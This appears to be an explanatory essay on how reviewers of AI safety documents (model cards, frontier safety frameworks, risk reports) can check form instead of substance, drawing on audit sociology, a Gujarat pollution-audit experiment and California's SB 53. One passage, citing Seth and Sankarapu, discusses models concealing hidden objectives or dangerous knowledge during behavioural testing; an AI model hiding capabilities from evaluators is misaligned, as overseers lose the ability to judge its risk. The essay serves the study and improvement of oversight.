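# Reviewers who check the form of compliance rather than its substance in AI oversight

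## What is reviewed, and what it means to check form or substance

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents about the safety of those systems, at first under their own policies and now increasingly under legal duties. Company staff, outside auditors and regulators review these documents, and software does some of the reading. Reviewers can check form, by confirming that a document exists and has the right sections, or substance, by finding out whether its statements are true, which takes longer and requires more access. Both kinds of review end in the same mark of approval, so a reader who sees only the mark may think a statement has been tested when the reviewer confirmed only that the document included it.

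Suppose a developer's safety framework requires experts to assess, before any release, whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer finishes a model and publishes a release report with a section headed "Expert assessment of biological risk", which concludes that the model gives novices no meaningful help towards such a weapon. A reviewer checking the report against a table of the framework's requirements finds the heading and ticks the row for the expert assessment. The reviewer would have ticked it even if the section's conclusion were false.

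### The documents and their reviewers

The release report in this case is a model card, also called a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model cards with a reporting standard called STREAM. It gives two main reasons for publishing model cards. The results are evidence for the developer's safety claims, and outsiders can scrutinise the methods.

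The rule about experts is in a different document, the frontier safety framework, which sets out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes such a framework as an organisation-wide policy that applies to every frontier system the developer builds. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve frameworks include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protection.

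A risk report is a developer's written assessment of how much risk its current models pose, with the evidence. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires a report every three to six months covering all its models publicly available at the time. The company commits to explaining in each report how the models' abilities, the routes to catastrophe and the safeguards relate to one another, judging the overall risk, and explaining whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic published the first such report in February 2026.

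The most demanding document is the safety case, which comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues insist that it must concern outcomes. A developer has not made a safety case if it shows only that the design meets a standard, that staff ran state-of-the-art tests, or that it followed its own framework. If the argument relies on the framework, it must also explain why following the framework makes the risk acceptable. All these documents can be artefacts, meaning documents or records that a rule requires, and so can simpler records such as test logs and sign-off sheets.

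The first people to review an artefact usually work for the company that wrote it. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report, colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of the company's own leaders. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

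Outside auditors are reviewers whom the developer does not employ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. It defines a frontier AI audit as including both and resting on deep access to non-public information. METR has recently done work in this direction with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR (2026) has also reviewed the part of Anthropic's first risk report that deals with AI systems automating research.

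Regulators read what the law requires developers to publish, and developers write for them. For example, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European requirements. Other reviewers are automated graders, programs (often language models) that score work against tests or a rubric, a list of written criteria. Developers can also use software for help with the rules. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) covers public tools, treats them as early-stage aids to orientation, and warns that a poor one may give a developer false confidence without evidence.

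### Form checks and substance checks

The verdict of a substance check depends on whether the claim under review is true, while the verdict of a form check would be the same either way.

Whether a check tests form or substance depends on the claim under review. Searching the release report for a heading is a good test of the claim that the report has that heading, because deleting the section would change the result. The same search is worthless as a test of the claim that the model gives novices no meaningful help, because the heading would be there whether or not that claim was true. One therefore has to name a claim before classifying a check, since the reviewer's actions alone don't show which kind it is. The claim should be one whose falsity would overturn the document's conclusion. In the example, that is the sentence on page 46, whereas the number of experts might be off by one without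 much consequence.

The amount of effort a review takes is also a poor guide to whether it checks substance. A team could spend a month confirming that every table in the release report follows the house template and learn nothing about biological risk. It could then change its verdict after a ten-minute call asking one of the experts whether they tested this model and agree with page 46.

Checking form is not a fault in itself. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored twenty evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 on nine points, including who the evaluators were, what access they had, and how they were chosen and paid. They say they judged how thorough the reporting was, not how well the evaluations were carried out. A report that disclosed and justified a lack of review would earn the full 2 points for review. The reports averaged 0.15 on selection and payment,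 which is useful evidence of how little the public can learn but doesn't show whether any of the evaluations was sound. METR's survey similarly records how many of twelve frameworks contain each of nine elements. All twelve have something on accountability, and seven state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. METR describes these as intentions, and its survey counts them as such.

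The failure begins when people treat a verdict about form as a verdict about truth. The reviewer's tick goes into a summary for the board, which reads that experts have assessed the biological risk and found it acceptable. If nobody has made the model safe or shown that it is safe, the summary is an example of paper safety, which is documentation that only declares a system safe.

### Seven questions a reviewer can ask

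Many checks fall between finding a heading and learning whether a model is dangerous, and engineers who review safety arguments in other industries do them in stages. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), a British safety engineering network's guide to a notation for drawing such arguments as diagrams, describes five stages. The reviewer works out what the argument is, looks for structural faults such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims, asks whether the argument is expressed fully enough, challenges it, and finally checks whether the cited evidence exists and supports the claims. Software may be able to do part of the structural stage, but the later stages take more thought and more knowledge of the field.

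The seven questions below cover much the same topics for an AI safety document. In the example, the developer writes that six biologists gave the model 40 tasks, that it scored 31% on average, and that a score of 50% would have been concerning.

| Question | What the reviewer needs | What the reviewer finds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | The published report | Yes, pages 41 to 46 |
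| Has it the required parts? | The framework's list of contents | Yes: qualifications, method, results, conclusion |
| Is it consistent? | The whole report, read against itself | 40 tasks in the method, 36 in the table of results |
| Did the developer carry out the described procedure? | Session logs, or the experts themselves | The experts did the work, on a version of the model that predates the last round of training |
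| Are the results accurate? | The model's raw answers and the scoring program | The program gave zero to correct answers in the wrong format; the true mark is 46% |
| Do the results support the claim? | The reasoning from the mark to the claim | No novice took part, and the developer gives no reason for choosing 50% |
| Is the claim enough for the decision? | The release plan | The claim covers novices using a chat window; customers will be able to retrain the model |

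The checks for existence and completeness find no problems here, but almost any developer could pass them by copying a list of headings. The consistency check is less clear, because the four missing tasks may have been left out by mistake or because the model did alarmingly well on them. The reviewer learns little when a document is consistent, since a careful liar leaves no such gap and honest people in a hurry leave many. A contradiction at least shows the reviewer where to investigate.

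Asking the experts whether the developer carried out the procedure is a substance check on that question. It may still be close to a form check on the risk itself, since people can follow a poor procedure faithfully. Anthropic's review of its first year under a framework, available on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), illustrates the difference. The company had finished its latest evaluations three days after the deadline, and reported that the delay had made them better. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. A reviewer comparing dates would have caught the lateness but missed the weak technique. Anthropic judged that the lapses it found posed minimal risk. Its current policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".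 A separate external review of risk reports, which the policy requires only in certain cases, is to cover the strength of the reasoning and any key claims that the reviewer disputes.

It is easy to confuse the accuracy of a result with its support for a claim. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an AI Lab Watch essay on evaluation reports for 2025 models, gives an example. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, with one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A reviewer who redid the arithmetic might well have confirmed both numbers. But the lower score is weak support for a claim that the model can do little, because a real user can often retry and keep the best result.

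The GSN standard has useful terms for describing weaknesses in this step from results to claim. Evidence can lack coverage. For example, 40 written tasks may leave out most of what a novice would have to do at a bench. Evidence can also lack relevance. The standard's illustration is test evidence from an earlier version of a piece of software being used to support a claim about a later one, and the same problem appears in the session logs in the example. Finally, evidence can lack robustness. The corrected mark of 46% is still below 50%, but it is close enough that one more scoring error or one better prompt could raise it above 50%.

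The last question is whether the claim supports the decision, and more work on the score can't answer it. The standard illustrates the problem with a caricature, an argument that a system is safe on Tuesdays. In the example, the claim about novices might be true and still not justify the release, because a customer who retrains the model is using a different model. Frameworks also set different thresholds. In the versions METR surveyed, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Microsoft's "High" level also covers help to an expert with a doctorate who is developing a novel threat. The same sentence on page 46 could therefore be enough to assess the model against OpenAI's threshold but not against Microsoft's.

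The standard sensibly puts its stages in order of necessity, because nobody can challenge an argument before understanding it. But the stages also run from easiest to hardest. The standard reports that reviewers often have to dig the argument out of the documents, and that whole rounds of comments can then be about presentation. A reviewer who starts with the easiest stage and has a fixed number of days may never reach the raw answers.

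### What a pass is worth

Probability turns the distinction into a scale. Call a report sound if its load-bearing claim is true. A check passes some share of sound reports and some share of unsound ones, and the worth of a pass is the ratio of the two shares:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | claim true) / P(pass | claim false)

This ratio is the probability that a report passes if its claim is true, divided by the probability that it passes if the claim is false. Someone who learns that a report has passed should multiply their previous odds on the claim by this ratio. A pure form check has a ratio of 1, so the odds don't change.

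Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that 80% of release reports are sound, which makes the odds 4 to 1. The tick-box reviewer passes 98% of sound reports and 95% of unsound ones. The ratio is 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03, the odds rise to about 4.13 to 1, and confidence goes from 80% to about 80.5%. A second reviewer rescores the raw answers and interviews the experts. This reviewer passes 90% of sound reports and 20% of unsound ones, for a ratio of 4.5. The odds become 18 to 1 and confidence reaches about 94.7%. For a thousand reports, 800 of them sound, the count runs like this:

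| | Sound reports that pass | Unsound reports that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form check | 784 of 800 | 190 of 200 | 80.5% | 61.5% |
| Substance check | 720 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 94.7% | 33.3% |

Many small checks add up very slowly. It would take 49 independent ticks, each with a ratio of 1.03, to match the single substance check. The ticks are not independent, because a developer with a good template gets all of them at once. A long table of satisfied requirements is therefore much weaker evidence than its length suggests.

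The ratio depends on the check, not on the reader's opinion of the developer. A sceptic who starts at 30% moves to about 31% after the tick and to about 66% after the substance check. The sceptic and the optimist still disagree afterwards, but they can agree that the substance check was more informative.

Even with these favorable numbers, the reviewer who checks substance rejects 80 sound reports, compared with 16 for the tick-box reviewer. Each of those 80 means a delay, an argument or extra tests for a developer whose claim was true. A record of past passes also doesn't show how often a reviewer passes reports with false claims, which is the lower term of the ratio. A reviewer who has approved fifty reports in a row may have seen fifty sound ones or may approve everything. To tell which, someone has to find out how the reviewer treats reports whose claims are false.

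### Fraud, capture, error, scope and Goodhart's law

If the developer had never engaged any experts and had made up the six pages, that would be fraud, which depends on what the author knew and intended. Whether a review is a form check depends on the reviewer's method, so the tick would be no better evidence of compliance even if every word on those pages were sincere. The two are linked because form checks easily let fraud through. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor takes on trust, and only audits at the highest level can rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the upper two not yet feasible. On that view, a reviewer in 2026 can check substance and still have to assume that nobody doctored the logs.

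Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is different from checking form rather than substance. A captured regulator might test the biological claim thoroughly and then suppress the result. The reviewer with the table of requirements might be wholly independent but check only form because there are forty other rows to get through that week. Incentives help to explain why reviewers fall back on form checks, but they are not part of the definition.

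Developers and reviewers can both make honest mistakes. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* notes that people who trusted the announcement of PaLM, a Google language model, would have ranked it above the earlier GPT-3.5, though it is now generally considered worse for most purposes. The article cautions that developers may exaggerate without meaning to, because a model's performance is hard to know. The 40 unsound reports that pass the substance check in the table are reviewers' mistakes, because that check could have caught the faults, whereas a reviewer who only looks for a heading has no way to find them.

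A reviewer can also properly test a claim that is narrower than the reader supposes. Rescoring the 40 tasks checks the substance of the mark, but its scope is too narrow if the board takes the result to cover a model that customers have retrained. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means examining one component in isolation and treating that as enough to judge the whole system. It is not sharply distinct from a form check, because the rescoring may have a ratio not far above 1 when measured against the board's larger claim. The two do need different repairs, since a narrow test can be extended while a search for headings has to be replaced.

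Under Goodhart's law, a measure degrades once it becomes a target, which is one way form checks arise. Suppose that before any framework required an expert assessment, 60% of developers with sound claims included one in their reports, compared with 15% of the rest. Finding that section then had a likelihood ratio of 4, almost as good as interviewing the experts. Once the assessment is required, the shares rise to 98% and 95%, and a reviewer doing the same check learns almost nothing. Staufer and colleagues note that companies under evaluation, in AI and elsewhere, have strong incentives to game audits and to influence how others report them. But many form checks were never informative, and Goodhart's law also applies to substance checks. For example, the experts' 40 tasks stop being a good test if a developer trains the next model to do badly on them.

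### Hard cases

A release report with no section on biological risk is surely a warning sign, and a reviewer can find the omission just by searching for the heading. The last column of the table above shows that, on the invented numbers, 26 reports in a thousand fail the form check, 16 of them sound and 10 unsound, so a failure lowers confidence from 80% to 61.5%. A pass can leave confidence almost unchanged while a failure lowers it noticeably, provided that developers with unsound claims omit the section somewhat more often. The verdict of a pure form check would not vary with the truth, so searching for the heading is only approximately a form check, and the approximation is good for passes and poor for failures. It makes sense to keep the search as a quick first screen and to follow up every failure.

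How serious a warning sign missing pages are depends on why they are missing. The developer may have skipped the assessment, or withheld it because it disliked the result or because the details would help an attacker. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by committing the company to disclose that a redaction exists whenever it makes one in a public risk report, and to aim to justify it briefly, so readers can tell whether a page was withheld or never written.

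Critics who read only the published text are harder to classify. AI Lab Watch, which had no access to models or logs, found that OpenAI's o3 had done well on one of four biology tests and had matched or substantially beaten human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed the model below its high-risk threshold, and did not explain how those scores supported that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a human baseline. Although AI Lab Watch only read documents, it checked the substance of the inference, because it tested whether the results supported the claim. A report with a better argument would have fared better. Somebody reading pages 41 to 46 with the same attention would notice, without special access, that no novice took part.

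The critic's finding is weaker evidence about whether the models were in fact dangerous. A company can have good reasons and explain them badly, and AI Lab Watch allows that some practices that look dubious may be better than the published summaries suggest. Reviewers also cannot find every problem by reading alone. They would not learn from the published text, for example, that the scoring program had given zero to correct answers.

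A true conclusion can also rest on bad evidence. Meta concluded from its own tests that one of its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities. According to AI Lab Watch, other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. The essay judges that the model did lack dangerous abilities but that Meta's reasoning was wrong. A reviewer who approved Meta's claim based on the original tests would have been right by luck, because they would have approved a dangerous model on the same evidence. A sensible verdict would be that the claim may well be true but this evidence does not show it, which a reviewer cannot record on a form with a single box for "satisfied".

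Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, use the term "fragile" for such cases. A safety claim is fragile when an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or when the evidence is not enough to support it. They stress that a fragile claim may still be true and useful. Their main argument implies that even lengthy testing can be a check of form. For example, a model that conceals a hidden objective during testing produces the same test record as a model without one. Both models are then equally likely to pass, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, however many weeks the testers spent.

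That is the extreme case, because a model that conceals imperfectly will sometimes reveal what it is hiding, and each slip lifts the ratio above 1. Seth and Sankarapu confine the argument to claims about hidden properties with very severe consequences. They think behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower matters, such as demographic bias or whether a model has a given ability, and they do not think methods for inspecting a model's internal workings are mature enough to close the gap alone. But the claim on page 46 is that the model lacks an ability. The developer could give the experts the right version of the model, score every answer correctly and include novices, and the exercise would still be a form check if the model were successfully concealing its knowledge of pathogens.

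## Why reviewers settle for form

Even a conscientious reviewer may tick off an expert assessment on a checklist without reading it. Sociologists have argued since the 1970s that conscientious people in ordinary organisations come to accept the form of compliance in place of its substance, and economists have measured how much reviewers' pay contributes to this. Most of their evidence comes from employment law and pollution control, so it applies to AI safety documents only by analogy.

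### Expected structures and separate work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and programmes) from what its staff do each day.

1. Laws, professions and public opinion establish certain structures as the mark of a responsible organisation, whether or not the structures work.
2. An organisation that has them gains legitimacy, and with it resources and some protection from charges of negligence. An organisation without them looks careless.
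3. The expected structures are general and the daily work is particular, so strict adherence would often get in the way of the work.

They conclude that organisations adopt the structures but let the work run separately, which they call decoupling, and minimise inspection because it would expose the gap between the two. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which a firm needs as a defence against claims of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

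Meyer and Rowan argue that outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and government agencies tend to take credentials at face value because a settled relationship with an organisation is more stable than one that relies on inspection. Inspecting people also implies that they may be incompetent or dishonest, which lowers morale. Good faith can therefore do damage, as an official inquiry found in the case of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Most of the people preparing its safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

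The theory predicts that inspection will be weakest where outsiders find the product hardest to judge. A customer or a government can examine a car and discredit it more easily than anyone can discredit a high school graduate. A claim that a language model gives novices no meaningful help towards a weapon is more like the graduate, because outsiders would find it hard to discredit.

The main objection is that structures adopted for appearance sometimes change conduct. Meyer and Rowan partly accept this. They write that staff who publicly commit to a structure also commit to making things work behind the scenes, but they take no position on whether the overall effect is good or bad. Their article is theoretical and ends by proposing studies, so it offers no data for either its argument or this concession. Anthropic found weak techniques when it reviewed its own compliance, which is a small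 piece of evidence for the objection, though it rests on the company's own account.

### Auditing the controls

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) focuses on the auditor rather than the organisation. He starts from the premise that political demand for accountability has grown faster than auditors' ability to meet it. Auditors often cannot judge the work itself, but they can examine internal controls such as procedures, sign-offs and records. If both premises hold, organisations will build such controls to make themselves auditable, and auditors will certify the controls. The public then takes the certificate as assurance about the work.

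An auditor who knows no biology could review the release report this way, by checking that the developer has a procedure for engaging experts, that a manager has signed the form, and that the session logs are on file. All three controls are in place even though the experts tested a version of the model from before the last round of training.

Auditing controls is often sensible, since nobody can watch every payment a bank makes, and a system that reliably stops bad payments is more useful than a few spot checks. This reasoning holds if the auditor tests whether the control works, for example by submitting a form with the wrong model version and seeing whether the manager signs it. That would check the substance of the control, though still not the biology.

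Power's later article, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, concedes that theories of symbolic adoption don't explain well how audit practices take hold and why they survive so much criticism. It proposes that people acquire habits of mind by producing an audit trail day after day. Those habits could favor substance or form. A researcher who must log the version of every model might begin to care which version the experts use, or might come to think that a complete log is the job. The article models this process but doesn't show how often each outcome occurs.

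### When the structure becomes the proof

The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman and her co-authors found that courts increasingly accepted companies' paperwork, even though they have the power to look behind it. In their theory, called legal endogeneity, employers respond to anti-discrimination law by creating grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. Managers come to regard these as signs of compliance, lawyers cite them in court, and judges begin to infer from their mere presence that the employer did not discriminate. The researchers conclude that employers partly write the standard by which judges assess them, which weakens the law even where discrimination took place.

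Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested this in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' structures more often over the period, and were most likely to do so when plaintiffs lacked clout or when the legal theory required a ruling on unobservable features of the organisation. A follow-up, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the presence of such structures. This is a correlation, and some of those employers may have had the better case. The rise in deference is harder to explain that way, because weak individual claims would not by themselves make judges reason from structures more often over time.

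Frontier safety frameworks began in a similar way. Developers invented them, and laws now require something like them. If regulators do what the judges did, they will come to treat a capability threshold or an internal safety board as proof of safety because responsible companies have one. This is a prediction, whereas Edelman and colleagues had 35 years of rulings to study. The finding about unobservable features makes it more plausible, since it is very hard to observe whether a model is hiding an ability.

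Catherine Albiston, who co-wrote the 2011 study, raised the objection about changed conduct in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book. She asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective and leaves the question to future research. The two studies of court opinions cannot answer it, because they measured what judges inferred, not what happened in the workplaces. Grievance procedures may have reduced discrimination in many firms. If so, having one was some evidence for the employer, with a likelihood ratio above 1, and the judges' mistake was to treat it as enough without asking how the procedure worked in the firm before them.

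### The reviewer's sums

A reviewer can settle for form without any of this social pressure, simply because digging doesn't pay. Let C be the extra cost of a thorough review, p the chance that a shallow review leads to blame for a missed fault, and L the penalty to the reviewer. The reviewer should dig if

C < p × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough review costs the reviewer $90,000 more than a shallow one, and the penalty for being blamed for a shallow review is $1 million. If 2% of shallow reviews lead to blame, the expected penalty is $20,000, so the reviewer saves $70,000 on average by staying shallow. If 15% do, the expected penalty is $150,000 and the thorough review is cheaper. The two choices cost the same at 9%.

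In the earlier count of a thousand reports, the tick-box reviewer passed 190 unsound ones. To be blamed in 9% of all cases, that reviewer would have to be blamed for 90 of those 190, or nearly half, which is a demanding threshold. The thorough reviewer also passed 40 unsound reports. If those lead to blame at the same rate, the break-even point rises from 9% to about 11.4%.

The value of p is low because the fault has to cause visible harm, somebody has to trace the harm to the claim on page 46, and the reviewer has to lack an excuse. A completed checklist is a good excuse. Meyer and Rowan observed that managers whose plans fail can point to their economic analyses to show that they acted prudently. A reviewer can point to a table of satisfied requirements in the same way. A reviewer who investigated the claims before approving the report has put a personal judgement on record and may be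 easier to blame.

The reviewer's calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. If each unsound report that gets through costs other people $5 million on average, and thorough review stops 150 more of them per thousand reviews, it saves those people an average of $750,000 per review. That is more than eight times the cost of digging, but a reviewer who faces blame in 2% of cases still has no financial reason to do it.

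The formula leaves out professional pride, which leads some reviewers to investigate thoroughly even at a loss. It also leaves out the risk of losing clients, which may matter more. A thorough reviewer fails more reports, and a client who chooses and pays the reviewer can hire someone else the next year.

### The Gujarat experiment

Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat worked under these conditions. Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hired and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator to change the auditors' incentives, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

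The existing scheme required audit teams to have technical degrees and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while visiting a typical textile plant three times and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped at least some of the measurements. The regulator believed the reports were useless for enforcement, and its own review of them was "mostly pro forma".

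The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small margin.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
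- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect a second reading. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reported readings with a second team's measurements under both sets of rules.

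| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings within the legal limit in audits, compared with back-checks | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings that back-checkers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

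Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particles, while back-checkers found that 59% were. The clustering in the second row is a sign that auditors invented readings, because an auditor who makes up a number has reason to choose one that passes without standing out. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new rules, but the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows that they did not stop.

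The figures also give a rough idea of how strongly a pass indicated compliance. Under the old rules, back-checkers found 44.3% of readings over the limit. If their measurements were right, auditors must have passed at least 65% of those to produce an excess of 28.8 points, so a reading within the limit was at most about 1.5 times as likely to pass as one over it. Under the new rules, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 7 times.

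Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones, so better auditors did not drive the result. This counts against the view that auditors who grow close to their clients cannot be impartial whatever the incentives. Higher pay alone is also an unlikely explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, but average pay rose by only 21,000. An auditor who did not fear a back-check would have made more money by inventing the numbers.

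The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. At the plants under the new rules, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers introduced it for all those auditors at once, without a randomly assigned comparison group.

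About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, mainly because of cleaner waste water. That difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Truthful audits changed conduct where plants faced a serious penalty. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was just above the limit.

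Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, the regulator's leaders approved a revised scheme in 2012, with random allocation, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors, and put it into effect in January 2015. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, also reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

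### Where qualified auditors are few

The experiment had 42 audit firms available in its first year and 34 in its second, and more wanted to take part than it needed. Random assignment works less well with only three firms. A company that knows one of the three will review it next year can cultivate them all, and conflicts of interest may rule out one or two. The threat of disqualification also weakens, because a regulator that bans one of three firms loses a third of its reviewing capacity.

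The back-checks needed a second group of qualified people. In Gujarat, these came from engineering colleges that held a different class of licence and never audited the plants in the study, so they had no clients there to protect. In a small field, the person who repeats the work may be a former colleague of the person who did it, or may hope to win the next contract. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers and auditors might eventually collude even in Gujarat, and their study lasted only two years.

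Reviewers also need time to learn a new client. A pollution auditor can be useful on the first visit, but someone reviewing a developer's models first has to learn its testing software, records and staff. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where the cost of starting is high, using financial audit as their example. Longer assignments save money but give the reviewer and the client more time to grow comfortable with each other.

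A small market might have the advantage that each auditor has a name to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in concentrated markets, but point out that even very concentrated markets do not reliably keep reporting honest without oversight, as recent American experience shows.

The most serious difference is that AI evaluations are harder to repeat than chimney measurements. Two teams with the same equipment can measure the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar numbers, but two teams asked whether a model helps novices build a weapon may choose different tasks, prompts and novices. An honest disagreement between them would look much like a false report. Paying auditors for agreement with a second team could then teach them to guess what that team will conclude.

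### Documents that cost almost nothing

In all these cases the paperwork took at least some effort to produce, and reviewers could learn a little from that effort. Suppose a developer that had carried out an expert assessment could write it up in three days, while one that had not would need thirty to invent tasks, scores and caveats that fit together. Few would spend thirty days on a fake, so six detailed pages would be modest evidence that experts had done the work. With a language model, either developer can produce the pages in an hour, so reviewers can no longer use them to tell the two apart, even if no rule has ever required such a section.

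Theoretical computer science met this problem early. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI tools, which have made it much easier to produce papers that solve or make progress on important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or the area. These papers are often good, so a paper no longer shows that its authors understand it. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at the major conferences, is becoming more frequent.

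The committee responded partly by making submission take effort and carry risk again. Each author may appear on at most five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names, so a weak paper uses up one of their five places and some of their reputation. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on camera and explains the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and treat a paper without a video as withdrawn.

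The video could become a formality. The conference confirms that every paper has one, but reviewers are not required to watch it. Confirming the upload checks only form, because authors who don't understand their work can still upload a video of themselves reciting a script written by a language model. Reviewers can learn more by watching the video, and they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. But they can't ask a recording a follow-up question, which is the easiest way to find out whether a speaker understands the script. STOC calls its rules experiments, and it will not announce its decisions on papers until February 2027.

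The cap has not kept submissions down. STOC had about 800 in each of the two previous years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, but its public list now holds 1,665. Spread over a programme committee of 99, that is about 17 papers per member, compared with about 8 for 800 submissions. Each hour a reviewer spends examining one paper closely now leaves less time for about twice as many others.

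Conference reviewers can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it or how, because the evidence is in the paper. People who review safety documents don't have this advantage. A release report describes events that took place elsewhere, so they can't establish just by reading it that, for example, six biologists spent a week with the right version of the model.

AI also makes some reviewing cheaper. STOC lets reviewers use language models to help check correctness and search earlier work. If software cut the cost of digging in the example from $90,000 to $15,000, a thorough review would be worth its cost even if blame followed in only 2% of cases. But the saving applies mainly to finding faults visible in the text, such as the mismatch between 40 tasks and 36, and much less to checking events that the text only describes.

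## Published frameworks and model cards

California now requires large AI developers to publish safety documents, New York will do so from January 2027, and European regulators can demand them. The three laws give officials very different powers to check whether companies do what their documents say, and none requires anyone outside the company to test a model before release. Outsiders have done much of the public checking so far by reading what the companies publish.

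### Duties to publish and powers to check

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and its publishing duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, the use of outside assessors and the risks of running its models inside the company. Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and a model card counts as one. The report must give basic facts such as the release date and supported languages, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

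A developer can meet most of these duties no matter what its model is like. If no outside evaluator took part, it can comply by saying so. It has to describe its thresholds, but the law doesn't say where to set them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that a company could in effect declare that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

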